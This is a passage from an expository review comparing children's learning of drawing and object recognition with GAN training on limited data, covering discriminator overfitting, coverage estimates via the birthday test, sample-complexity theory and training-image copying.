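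With no labels, this network was over 90 per cent accurate at judging which of two points was further away, and came close to 100 per cent on most tests of what happens when a hand moves an object. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. But the network generates images poorly because it makes a single best guess, so its predictions blur whenever several outcomes are possible.

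Other recent studies use child-view video to investigate different abilities, including word learning (*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, 2025; *EgoBabyVLM*, 2026) and reactions to impossible events (*Probing Where Surprise Happens*, 2026).

### Children take years to draw recognisably

A five-year-old has seen millions of images and still draws many things badly. *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings* (Long, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports on drawings made by children on a touchscreen in a children's museum. A recorded voice named something to draw, such as a cat or a piano, and the children had 30 seconds to draw it. After filtering, the dataset contained 37,770 drawings of 48 categories by 8,084 children aged 2 to 10. A classifier using features from an image-recognition network correctly identified 38.6 per cent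 of the drawings in a set balanced across categories, compared with 2 per cent by chance. Its accuracy rose steadily with the children's age.

Some of the improvement comes from better hand control. The children also traced two shapes, and Long and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included tracing skill, age and the effort put into each drawing. The odds of producing a recognisable drawing were about 29 per cent higher for a child one standard deviation older than average, and about 31 per cent higher for a child one standard deviation better at tracing. Age therefore mattered even among children who traced equally well.

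Practice at drawing a particular thing made no measurable difference to how recognisable children's drawings of it were. Ice cream cones were among the best-recognised drawings, although children rarely drew them, according to their parents. Dogs were a common subject, but the drawings often looked like other animals. However, the practice figures came from only 50 parents, and practice at drawing anything may help with drawing everything else.

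In an earlier paper, *Developmental Changes in Drawing Production Under Different Memory Demands*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether young children simply forget what things look like. They asked 253 children aged 4 to 9 in San Jose and Beijing to draw 12 familiar things. For half of the drawings the children heard only the name, and for the other half they also had a photograph in front of them. Adults found older children's drawings easier to identify in both cities, but the photograph made no measurable difference. The children in Beijing drew more recognisably than those in San Jose, although they were no better at tracing.

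The age at which improvement stops is less clear. Stanford's Bing Nursery School reports that in the children's drawings Long collected earlier at a museum, recognisability levelled off at around age six or seven, whereas the 2023 experiment found steady gains up to nine.

Children also improve at recognising drawings. In the 2024 study, three-year-olds choosing between four options did only slightly better than chance on other children's drawings, although they matched photographs correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Long and colleagues suggest that children gradually learn which features distinguish one thing from another, and that this helps with both drawing and recognising. The two skills had a correlation of 0.53 across categories, but the study covered only 16 categories and did not follow individual children over time.

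### Built-in structure or earlier training

People may need only one example because they are born with structure that a GAN lacks, such as a tendency to see the world as objects made of parts, or a character as strokes. Or they may need only one because they have already done most of the learning.

The best evidence for built-in structure is that children and networks rely on different features. Huber and colleagues showed children pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When 4- to 6-year-olds chose one of the two, they chose the shape 88 per cent of the time. The networks' answers matched the shape between 8 and 57 per cent of the time, and the figure for the network trained on the most photographs, 3.6 billion, was 45 per cent. More images alone are therefore not enough to produce a child's preference for shape.

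Children also seem to need fewer images than networks do. Teenagers of 13 to 15 recognised distorted pictures about as well as the network trained on 3.6 billion photographs. Counting repeats, that network had processed 7.2 billion images, about nine times the teenagers' 779 million fixations. But this advantage depends on how images are counted. A network trained on 14 million distinct photographs did about as well as a six- or seven-year-old, and the lower estimate of how many images a child of that age has seen is also about 14 million.

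The youngest children in this experiment were four, so they could already have learned to prefer shape. Evidence from infants is mixed. According to *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, babies recognise simple shapes in any orientation soon after birth, but recognition in clutter, noise or unusual lighting does not reach adult level until at least age ten.

Orhan and Lake's results support the other explanation. Their networks had no built-in notion of an object, yet they grouped animals, vehicles and food separately and could roughly locate objects in a picture. At least some of this knowledge can therefore be learned from a few weeks of what a child sees, though this does not prove that children learn it the same way. The networks were weakest at separating objects from their backgrounds and at drawing their parts, the abilities that supporters of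 built-in structure expect a generic learner to lack. The study of newborn vision supports a similar conclusion with less data. Its networks learned useful object features from simulated surroundings containing a single object, because an animal that moves around sees one object from many angles.

Aw and colleagues tested the effect of structure more directly by changing the training method while keeping the video the same. The network did much worse when it had to fill in equal shares of both frames instead of most of the second. They argue that people are born with a small framework (an architecture, a learning rule and ways of reading out answers) and that experience supplies the content. Their results fit this argument, but they tested motion and depth, not drawing.

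For drawing, the evidence is harder to interpret. BPL, the program with pen strokes built in, needed only five alphabets to come close to human performance. But a photograph did not help four-year-olds draw a rabbit, which suggests that an inborn sense of parts and strokes is not enough. Children's years of improvement could come from learning or from the brain and hand maturing on their own, and Long and colleagues' data can't separate the two.

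Counting images also leaves out how people get them. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a million frames contain much less information than a million unrelated photographs. But children choose what to look at. In the journal version of *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber and colleagues note that people usually direct their eyes to the most informative places, whereas the networks trained mostly on photographs from the web. The networks trained on child S's video benefited from the child's choices but could not choose what to look at themselves. Children who draw also see how moving their hand changes the picture, which photographs cannot show.

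## Shrinking a dataset of faces: how the discriminator overfits

Children have seen millions of images by the time they can draw a recognisable cat. A GAN that starts from random weights has no such experience, so it learns everything about a class from images of that class. In 2020, Karras and colleagues took a GAN that worked well and trained it on fewer and fewer photographs of faces to find out how many it needed.

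### The experiment

They used StyleGAN2, a GAN for photographic images that several of them had helped to design, and the 70,000 faces of FFHQ. They shrank the images to 256 × 256 pixels to reduce the computation needed for the many runs. They also tried BigGAN, another leading design, but about half of its runs failed to converge, while repeated runs of StyleGAN2 gave nearly identical FIDs.

For each run they drew a random subset of the faces, shuffled it and started from new random weights. They computed every FID between 50,000 generated images and all the real faces, even when the GAN had trained on only 1,000 of them.

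In every run, FID fell at first and then rose, and the rise began sooner when there were fewer faces. Without augmentation (altering the images the discriminator sees), quality and diversity were generally poor below 30,000 faces.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, ran a similar test with StyleGAN2 on the same faces and on LSUN-Cat, a collection of cat photographs. The table gives their best FID from each run. The second column is calculated from Karras and colleagues' schedule, in which the discriminator received 25 million real images per run.

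| Training images | Times each image appears in 25 million | FID, faces | FID, cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 833 | 6.16 | 10.12 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 14.75 | 17.93 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 26.60 | 34.69 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 62.16 | 182.85 |

With all 70,000 faces, the discriminator sees each one about 357 times. Generated images hardly ever repeat, because the generator makes new ones at every step. A discriminator that recognised the images it had seen before would therefore almost never be wrong, and a face is much easier to recognise after 25,000 appearances than after 357. The small runs reached their best FIDs, which the table reports, well before the end of training, so by then their discriminators had seen each image fewer times than the second column lists.

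Some of the rise in FID would happen even with a perfect learner. Karras and colleagues simulated a generator that only outputs its own training images. Its FID was close to zero with 20,000 or more faces, but with 2,000 or fewer the shortage of images dominated the score. With 1,000 faces, it scored about the same as their GAN with augmentation, which Zhao and colleagues list at 21.29. Ordinary StyleGAN2's FID was about three times as high.

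### From overlapping scores to a useless gradient

Karras and colleagues plotted the discriminator's raw scores throughout training. A raw score is the discriminator's output before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. A positive score means the image is probably real, a negative score means it is probably generated, and zero means the two are equally likely.

At first the discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped heavily. They then drifted apart, with the real images moving above zero and the generated ones moving about as far below it. FID began to get worse at around the point where the overlap ended. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Deceive D*, found the same pattern when they compared 7,000 faces with 70,000. The scores overlapped at the start of both runs but separated much faster with 7,000 faces, and late in training the discriminator in that run classified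 every image correctly and with high confidence.

High accuracy could just mean that the generator was bad, so Karras and colleagues also had the discriminator score a validation set of real faces that they had kept out of training. As the drift continued, it scored these faces more and more like generated images. It was now separating the faces it had trained on from all others, instead of real faces from generated ones.

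Zhao and colleagues measured this overfitting on CIFAR-10. When they trained on 10 or 20 per cent of its 50,000 photographs, the discriminator's accuracy on the training images rose to nearly 100 per cent, while its accuracy on validation images fell below 30 per cent. It therefore classified most new real photographs as generated.

The last stage of overfitting appears in the gradient that reaches the generator. For a 256 × 256 colour image, this gradient has 196,608 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. In Karras and colleagues' example pictures, the gradient becomes very simple as training continues without augmentation. It comes to depend on only a few features, so nothing corrects mistakes elsewhere in the image, and the generator can start producing nonsensical images. The evidence for this stage is weaker than for the other two because it consists of example pictures, not a measurement.

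*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation for why GANs are unstable. The GAN objective specifies which images the generator should produce overall, but not which random vector should produce which image. Infinitely many assignments are equally good, and the generator keeps drifting between them during training. This could cause trouble with any amount of data, but it can't by itself explain the face experiment, where the objective was the same in every run and only the number of faces changed. Karras and colleagues showed that augmentation, which changes the images given to the discriminator, kept the two groups of scores overlapping and stopped the collapse. Overfitting by the discriminator is therefore the most likely cause.

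Augmentation does not always remove the overfitting completely. In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021), a discriminator trained with augmentation on 1,000 FFHQ faces still did badly on validation images.

### Two ways to measure overfitting

Karras and colleagues turned these observations into two numbers, both of which are 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when it is complete:

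$$r_v=\frac{A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{val}}}{A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{gen}}}\qquad r_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sign}(d_i)$$

Each A is the average raw score of one group of images (training, validation or generated) over four consecutive batches of 64. The raw scores of the n = 256 training images in those batches are d₁ to dₙ. The sign of a score is +1 if positive and −1 if negative.

The first measure, r_v, shows where the discriminator's average output for validation images falls between its averages for training images and generated ones. Suppose it averages +2 on training images and −2 on generated images. If it averages +1.5 on validation images, r_v is 0.5 / 4, or about 0.13, and the discriminator scores new faces much like the ones it was trained on. If it averages −1.6 on them, r_v is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9, and it scores new faces almost like generated ones.

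This measures overfitting directly, but it needs validation images, and somebody with only 1,000 photographs would rather train on all of them. The second measure, r_t, needs only the training images. It equals the share of them that the discriminator scores as positive minus the share it scores as negative. If 80 per cent are positive, r_t is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is the level that Karras and colleagues' adaptive augmentation is designed to maintain. They found r_t much less sensitive to the chosen target than the average raw score.

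The drawback of r_t is that it does not distinguish a discriminator that has memorised its training images from one that is correctly rejecting a poor generator's images, since both give the training images positive scores. This mattered little in practice, because both measures worked well for controlling augmentation and gave better results than the best fixed amount. Jiang and colleagues later used r_t in their own method, and also tried versions based on the signs of the generated images' scores.

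### Why isolated images give no direction

A simple calculation shows what the generator loses. The ideal discriminator's score depends only on p_data and p_g, the densities of real and generated images. Undoing the sigmoid turns it into a raw score f*, and *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) gives the short derivation:

$$f^*(x)=\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\log p_g(x)$$

$$\nabla f^*(x)=\nabla\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\nabla\log p_g(x)$$

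The second line is the direction in which the raw score rises fastest. It points towards images that are more common among real ones and away from images the generator already makes too often.

If a property such as brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both real and generated images, but averages 2 in the real ones and 0 in the generated ones, the formula gives f*(x) = 2x − 2. The slope is 2 everywhere, so every generated image gets the same useful signal to become brighter. Once the generated images also average 2, the score is 0 everywhere and the signal disappears.

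Suppose that the discriminator has seen only three real images, with brightness 1.3, 2.1 and 2.8, and that the density of real images is zero everywhere else. A generated image with brightness 2.0, close to a real one, then gets the same lowest possible score as one with brightness −5. Moving either image slightly doesn't change its score, so the generator has no slope to follow.

Having more images does not change this in principle. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) proves that a finite set of real images and a finite set of generated ones have no image in common, with probability 1, even when the two underlying distributions are identical. A perfect discriminator for these sets gives 1 to every training image and 0 to every generated one, however good or bad the generator is, so its scores don't measure the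 generator's progress. The discriminator is also trained to label good new faces "generated", so the labels become more misleading as the generator improves.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves a related result, that if real and generated images occupy separate regions, there is a perfect discriminator whose gradient is zero on all of them. To test how easy such a discriminator is to find, the researchers froze a generator after 25 passes through its training data, when its images were very good, and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly fell to zero.

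GANs do learn, although this argument implies they hardly should. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The training objective fixes the discriminator's scores only at the images it sees, so infinitely many discriminators are equally good, and some of them have useless gradients. The network's architecture and how it is trained determine which one a run produces. Neural networks tend to vary smoothly between the points they have fitted, and this smoothness, which the objective doesn't require, gives the generator a gradient to follow.

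This may explain the face experiment. Early in training, a smooth discriminator can detect only broad differences, such as wrong colours or a missing nose, and its slope resembles the useful one in the brightness example. With more training it fits individual images, and the slope between them stops being meaningful. Fitting 1,000 images individually takes less time than fitting 70,000, so the useful period ends sooner with the smaller set. If so, extra data delays the failure but doesn't remove its cause. Thanh-Tung and colleagues saw something similar on a toy problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points, where the discriminator still overfitted when given a larger sample that was enough to describe both clouds.

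The usual fix for weak gradients, having the generator maximise log D, does not help here. It makes the gradient larger when the discriminator is confident, but the gradient's direction still comes from the slope of the discriminator's raw score.

An overfitted discriminator can also do worse than give no direction. Thanh-Tung and colleagues point out that it pulls generated images towards particular training images instead of towards faces in general. If a generated image happens to land very close to a training image, the discriminator's score has to jump from low to high over a tiny distance, so the gradient there becomes enormous. It then outweighs all the others in the batch, and the generator's next update moves many of its images towards that one photograph. The result is mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. (Whether the generator goes on to copy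 its training images is a separate question.)

### Shrinking the discriminator

Karras and colleagues found that shrinking the discriminator, which should leave it less room to memorise, did not prevent overfitting and generally made FID worse. They reduced the number of feature maps (the channels that hold the features a layer detects) by the same factor in every layer.

Zhao and colleagues got a slightly more encouraging result with BigGAN on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They repeatedly halved the number of channels in both networks. The smaller networks overfitted less, and FID improved from 39.78 at full size to 29.02 at a quarter of the channels. But the full-size networks scored 21.58 with 10,000 images and 9.59 with all 50,000. Shrinking the networks therefore improved FID less than doubling the data did. The two results may differ because Karras and colleagues shrank only the discriminator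 and used a different GAN and different images.

Thanh-Tung and colleagues' theory gives one reason why shrinking the discriminator is a poor way to prevent overfitting. They proved that a simple network can separate any two sets of images if its size is proportional to the number of images multiplied by the number of pixels. A smaller network is therefore enough to memorise a smaller dataset. But judging whether an eye looks right takes the same ability with 1,000 faces in the dataset as with 70,000. A discriminator that is too small to memorise 1,000 faces may well be too small to detect flaws in a generated one.

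Restricting the discriminator in other ways has a similar limit. The common R1 penalty discourages the score from changing sharply around real images. When Zhao and colleagues increased its strength 10,000-fold for StyleGAN2 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, FID improved from 34.05 to 26.87, still far from the 11.07 StyleGAN2 reached with the full collection. A further tenfold increase made FID worse. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, the penalty at its default strength made training on ImageNet stable but lowered a standard quality score by 45 per cent.

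### When 50,000 images are too few

Karras and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10, for years a standard test for new GAN designs, is a limited-data benchmark, though few people had thought of it as small. The best earlier FID was 5.59. Their starting point, a class-conditional StyleGAN2, scored 6.96. Augmentation alone lowered this to 3.49, and also adjusting the network for CIFAR-10 lowered it to 2.42.

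The effect of augmentation indicates whether the discriminator has enough images. On 140,000 faces (FFHQ plus its mirror images), every kind of augmentation that Karras and colleagues tried made results worse, because the discriminator already had enough images. On CIFAR-10, augmentation halved the FID, so the discriminator had been short of images. Zhao and colleagues observed this shortage directly. Even when they used all 50,000 photographs, the gap between the discriminator's accuracy on training and validation images kept growing. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images in each of its 10 categories, and in Karras and colleagues' runs the discriminator was shown 100 million real images, which means each photograph was shown 2,000 times.

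This casts some doubt on earlier comparisons between GANs. A design that beat another on CIFAR-10 may have done so only because it was slower to overfit. Karras and colleagues found that three features of StyleGAN2 that help at higher resolutions made it worse on CIFAR-10, and warned that conclusions from this dataset may not apply to others.

A discriminator can overfit even on ImageNet's 1.28 million images without ruining the generator's output. BigGAN's discriminator was more than 98 per cent accurate on ImageNet's training images but only 50 to 55 per cent accurate on its validation images, whichever restrictions the designers put on it. They concluded that it had memorised the training images. Yet BigGAN had by far the best FID on ImageNet at the time, and its images did not look like copies of their nearest training images. The designers argued that the discriminator's job is to pass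 on what is in the training data, and that it does not need to generalise.

So a discriminator can memorise a great deal and still help the generator improve. One possible reason is that half of the new photographs still passed as real, while the training accuracy suggests that hardly any generated images did. The discriminator probably still scored validation images well above generated ones, which would keep r_v below 1. When the training set was a fifth of CIFAR-10 or less, fewer than 30 per cent of new photographs passed. BigGAN's training on ImageNet still collapsed eventually, and its designers had to stop it early, but on 292 million images it stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps.

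Newer designs still have this problem. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, trained R3GAN, the simplified GAN from early 2025, on about 3,600 microscope images of human embryos. With settings modelled on those for FFHQ, FID stayed at around 259. They write that on so small a set the discriminator tends to memorise the images within the first fifth of training. In that run, the first fifth was 60,000 images, so the discriminator had seen each embryo picture at most 17 times. They inferred the memorisation from how FID changed during training and did not test validation images. They also blame a schedule that reduced the learning rate too early. FID fell to 36 after they changed the schedules, trained for longer and increased the augmentation.

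### Why copying a drawing does not fail in this way

A person copying an unfamiliar letter has even less data than any of these GANs, but studying the letter for another hour does not make their copies worse.

The main reason is that the copyist already knows, from years of reading and looking, which differences between two drawings matter, such as a missing stroke, and which don't, such as a slight tilt. Seeing one more letter barely changes this knowledge. A discriminator that starts from random weights has to learn what faces are like from the same 1,000 photographs that it is learning to recognise, so it has no independent way to find out that the lighting in photograph 412 is particular to that photograph, while having two eyes is typical of faces.

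Results from both literatures fit this explanation. In the Omniglot recognition test, people who had seen one drawing of a new character were wrong only 4.5 per cent of the time when picking out another drawing of it. Zhao and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fraction of CIFAR-10, and after seeing at least 5,000 photographs it still rejected most new ones from the same collection. The tasks are quite different, but both test whether a learner accepts a new example of something it has already seen.

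The person also has an easier goal. A copy succeeds if it shows the same letter, even if the copyist can tell it from the original. The GAN objective rewards the discriminator for telling the training images from everything else, including flawless new faces. A person with a single example can still make mistakes, such as copying a flourish that only one writer uses, but looking at the letter 25,000 times would not spread that mistake to the rest of the drawing.

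## Counting duplicates: how many images it takes to cover a class

A person copying an unfamiliar letter only has to produce one recognisable drawing, but a GAN trained on faces has to produce every kind of face as often as it appears in real photographs. A generator that made only one perfect face would fail, because the discriminator would soon learn to reject that face. Part of the gap between how many images GANs and people need therefore comes from the task itself. The size of that part depends on how much of a class a GAN covers and how many images full coverage would take.

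### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated coverage by looking for repeated images. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about one half, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, a generator that can make only a limited number of different images will start to repeat itself, and the batch size at which repeats appear indicates how many it can make, which statisticians call the support size.

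Suppose a generator makes N different images, all equally likely, and somebody draws a batch of s. The second image differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. Multiplying these gives the probability that the batch contains no duplicate:

$$P(\text{no duplicate})=\prod_{i=1}^{s-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{N}\right)\approx e^{-s^2/2N}$$

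The approximation works because 1 − x is close to e⁻ˣ when x is small, and because the numbers from 1 to s − 1 add up to roughly s²/2. If half of all batches contain a duplicate, then s²/2N = ln 2, so N is about 0.72 s². Arora and Zhang dropped the 0.72 and estimated N as s².

Two generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates:

1. The generator makes a batch of s images.
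2. A program picks out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. A person looks at those pairs and decides whether any of them are duplicates.
4. The researchers repeat this with new batches and other values of s, until they find the size at which at least half of the batches contain a duplicate.

The program compared pixels for faces, which are centred and aligned in the dataset, and features from a classifier for CIFAR-10. A program that misses duplicates makes the estimate too high, so Arora and Zhang treated their numbers as upper limits. A follow-up, *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017), notes that the human check prevents false positives.

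They tested three GANs on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. DCGAN was a standard early design, MIX+DCGAN combines three DCGANs, and ALI adds a network that turns images back into random vectors. On CIFAR-10 they tested Stacked GAN, a class-conditional model, one class at a time.

| GAN and class | Batch size with a duplicate half the time | Estimated support (s²) | Training images of the class |
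|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 | 5,000 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cats, trucks | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars, frogs | 50 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

DCGAN could make fewer different faces than it had trained on. When Arora and Zhang raised the batch size to 640, 90 per cent of batches contained a duplicate. The formula then gives a support of about 89,000, which roughly agrees with the 115,000 from batches of 400. The duplicated faces were not copies of training photographs, since the closest training photographs looked clearly different. ALI did better, with a support of about a million, but that is still small for faces. Arora and Zhang point out that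 most people know several thousand others, and that the only doubles among them are twins.

The estimate can mislead when some images are much more common than others. If a generator made one particular image a tenth of the time and otherwise never repeated itself, about 61 per cent of batches of 20 would contain a duplicate. The test would suggest a support of 400, although the generator could make an unlimited number of different images. Something similar happened with a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, where 43 of 900 images had the same noise pattern. Repeating one image too often is also a failure, but it is a different problem from being able to make only a small number of images.

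A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a duplicate. CelebA shows only about 11,000 different people, so a batch of 400 real photographs would contain around seven pairs showing the same person. A judge who counted those as duplicates would find some in nearly every batch of real photographs. Arora and Zhang were looking for near-identical images, a much stricter standard, but they report no test of how often their judges found duplicates among real photographs.

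Later counts confirm that the result depends heavily on how alike two faces must be to count as one person. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used a face-recognition network to identify duplicates and estimated about 60,000 distinct faces from a GAN trained on 20,000. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross, 2023) estimated the number of different people without searching for duplicates. A face-recognition network places every generated face on the surface of a many-dimensional sphere. Dividing the estimated area that all the faces cover by the area that one person's photographs take up gives the number of people. For StyleGAN3, a successor of StyleGAN2 trained on the 70,000 faces of FFHQ, this was at most 1.43 million if the recognition network may confuse two strangers 0.1 per cent of the time. Allowing 1 per cent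 reduced the limit to 17,960, and allowing 10 per cent reduced it to 562. These limits range from about twenty times the number of training photographs to less than one per cent of it.

### What a limited discriminator cannot detect

Arora and Zhang ran their test because of a theorem published the same year. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what a generator has achieved when the discriminator can no longer tell its images from real ones. They measured the difference between two distributions μ and ν by the largest gap in average score that any discriminator D of a given architecture could produce:

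$$d(\mu,\nu)=\max_{D}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\,\right|$$

Take m images at random from the real distribution, and consider a generator that makes only those m images, each equally often. Arora and colleagues proved that no discriminator with p weights can find a gap larger than ε, except with a tiny probability, once

$$m\ge\frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

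Here c is a fixed constant and L is an upper limit on how fast the score changes as the weights change. The proof starts with a single discriminator. The chance that its average score over m random images differs from its average over the whole distribution by more than ε shrinks exponentially as mε² grows. There are infinitely many possible discriminators, but two with nearly the same weights give nearly the same scores, so a finite list can represent all of them. The length of that list grows exponentially with p. If mε² is larger than p by a logarithmic factor, the chance that any discriminator on the list has an error larger than ε is tiny.

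A generator that produces only a limited set of images can thus come close to the best possible value of the objective. A bigger training set does not help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator. The m images need not be in the training set, so this failure is different from copying.

The theorem still allows a great deal of variety, though. For a discriminator with a million weights and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, before the constant and the logarithm. That is far above the 160,000 faces estimated for DCGAN, so the theorem can't fully explain such a small support. Better evidence that the discriminator's size matters comes from an experiment in which Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes, the largest about 64 times the smallest. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off. They called this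 a crude first test.

A large discriminator can memorise a small training set, while a small one may fail to detect that the generator lacks variety. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes this as a balance that several practical GANs happen to strike well. Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, showed that both problems can in principle be avoided if the discriminators are especially good at telling apart the distributions that this kind of generator can produce. The number of images needed to learn the whole distribution then grows only polynomially instead of exponentially. The result applies to discriminators matched to their generators, and an ordinary GAN's discriminator has no such guarantee.

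### The price of covering a distribution

The number of images a perfect learner would need depends on how one measures the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN objective minimises in theory, cannot be used to find this number. Arora and colleagues showed that for a bell-shaped distribution it always equals its maximum, log 2, however many images the sample contains, because near matches do not reduce it.

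The Wasserstein distance does give credit. If the two distributions are piles of earth, it is the average distance the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, trace the basic result to the mathematician Richard Dudley. When a distribution is spread over d dimensions, with d greater than 2, the expected distance between it and a random sample of n points shrinks in proportion to

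$$n^{-1/d}$$

Ten evenly spaced points on a line of length 1 leave gaps of 0.1. A square needs 100 points for the same gaps, a cube needs 1,000, and a d-dimensional cube needs 10ᵈ. Halving the gaps takes 2ᵈ times as many points, or 8 times as many in three dimensions and 1,024 times in ten. A learner with 1,000 images in ten dimensions would need about a million to halve its error.

If d were the number of pixel values in a 256 × 256 colour image, halving the error would multiply the number of images needed by a number with about 59,000 digits, and no GAN could have made a convincing face.

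The rate n⁻¹ᐟᵈ is a worst case in two ways. It applies to distributions that fill all d dimensions, but real photographs occupy a very small part of the space of possible images, since random pixel values almost never look like anything. It also describes how fast the error shrinks once n is large. Weed and Bach proved that the error can fall much faster at first when the data have different structure at different scales. If faces came in 50 tight clusters, for instance, the first few hundred images would remove most of the error by showing where the clusters are.

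The number of images needed to cover a class depends on its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images can vary. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. In d dimensions, doubling the radius around an image takes in about 2ᵈ times as many neighbours, so d can be estimated from how fast the number of neighbours grows with the radius. To check the method, they had a GAN make dog pictures with all but 10 of its random inputs fixed, and the estimates came out at around 10. The table gives the ranges of their estimates, which depend on how many neighbours the method uses, and the corresponding values of 2ᵈ.

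| Dataset | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Increase in images needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 to 13 | 128 to 8,192 times |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 to 26 | 512 to 67 million times |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13 to 26 | 8,192 to 67 million times |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 26 to 43 | 67 million to 8.8 trillion times |

Pope and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated images and found that images with more independent ways of varying took more examples to learn, while enlarging them made almost no difference. Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024), in *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models*, proved a matching result for GANs. With suitably chosen networks, a GAN's error shrinks as n⁻¹ᐟᵈ, where n is the number of training images and d is the intrinsic dimension. This is close to the best rate any method can guarantee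 for all distributions of that dimension. Their proof ignores the difficulty of training, so it applies to the best generator the networks could represent, which a real training run may not find.

Even by the lower estimates, covering a class fully takes a very large number of images. GANs improve much faster than you would expect from the table. In Zhao and colleagues' runs on faces, FID fell by more than half when the training set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 images. But FID depends on averages and covariances, which take far fewer images to estimate than a whole distribution, so a GAN can reach a good FID while large parts of the class are missing.

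### When GANs copy their training images

A GAN trained on very few images can reproduce them instead of generating new ones. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on between 200 and 30,000 images of faces, flowers or bedrooms. They generated 1,024 images with each model and counted an image as a copy if its pixels were close enough to those of some training image. This test is strict, because a copy shifted slightly to one side might not count.

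With the smallest sets, the generators made almost exact copies. Copying fell as the sets grew, and it also fell with the intrinsic dimension x of the training set, following the curve

$$P(\text{copy})=a^{\,bx-c}$$

where a was between 0.96 and 0.98 in all the experiments. Each extra dimension therefore cuts copying by the same factor. Feng and colleagues describe the fall with the number of images n as exponential too, but their own formulas imply something slower. In their data x grows with the logarithm of n, and substituting this turns the curve into a power of n. Each doubling of the dataset, and not each additional thousand images, then cuts copying by a constant factor.

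They used the curve to predict copying from a single small subset, with a median error of about 2.4 percentage points. But the evidence for the curve's exact shape is limited. For StyleGAN2 on faces and on flowers, they fitted it to only three dataset sizes, so a close fit was nearly certain. When they used the formula in reverse, to predict the number of images from the level of copying, the typical error was about 1,600 images, but for BigGAN on bedrooms it was nearly 15 million.

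Feng and colleagues also paid people to rate the images. In three of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, rated quality was high when the generator copied its training images, fell as the dataset grew, and rose again once there were enough images for the generator to make good new ones. The other three showed only half of this pattern. Copying also improves FID. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026), a generator of chest X-rays reproduced 47 training images when trained on 875 and none when trained on 28,007. Yet the smaller sets gave better FIDs because of the copying.

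A few copies appear even with larger sets. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) generated about a million images with each of five GANs trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The number of photographs copied almost exactly ranged from 49, for the GAN with the worst FID, to 150, for the one with the best. Two diffusion models copied 232 and 301, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) confirms that diffusion models also copy less as the training set grows. Some photographs seem easier to copy than others. A StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 copied 361 images, and a diffusion model copied 244 of the same ones, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

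### Why they copy so little

In theory, a GAN trained on a finite set of images should normally learn to copy them. Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow (2018), in *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, explain why this seldom happens. To copy reliably, a generator has to turn almost every random vector into one of the training images. But it trains on only a finite number of vectors, and a network whose output varies smoothly with its input will turn a new vector between two of them into something between two training images.

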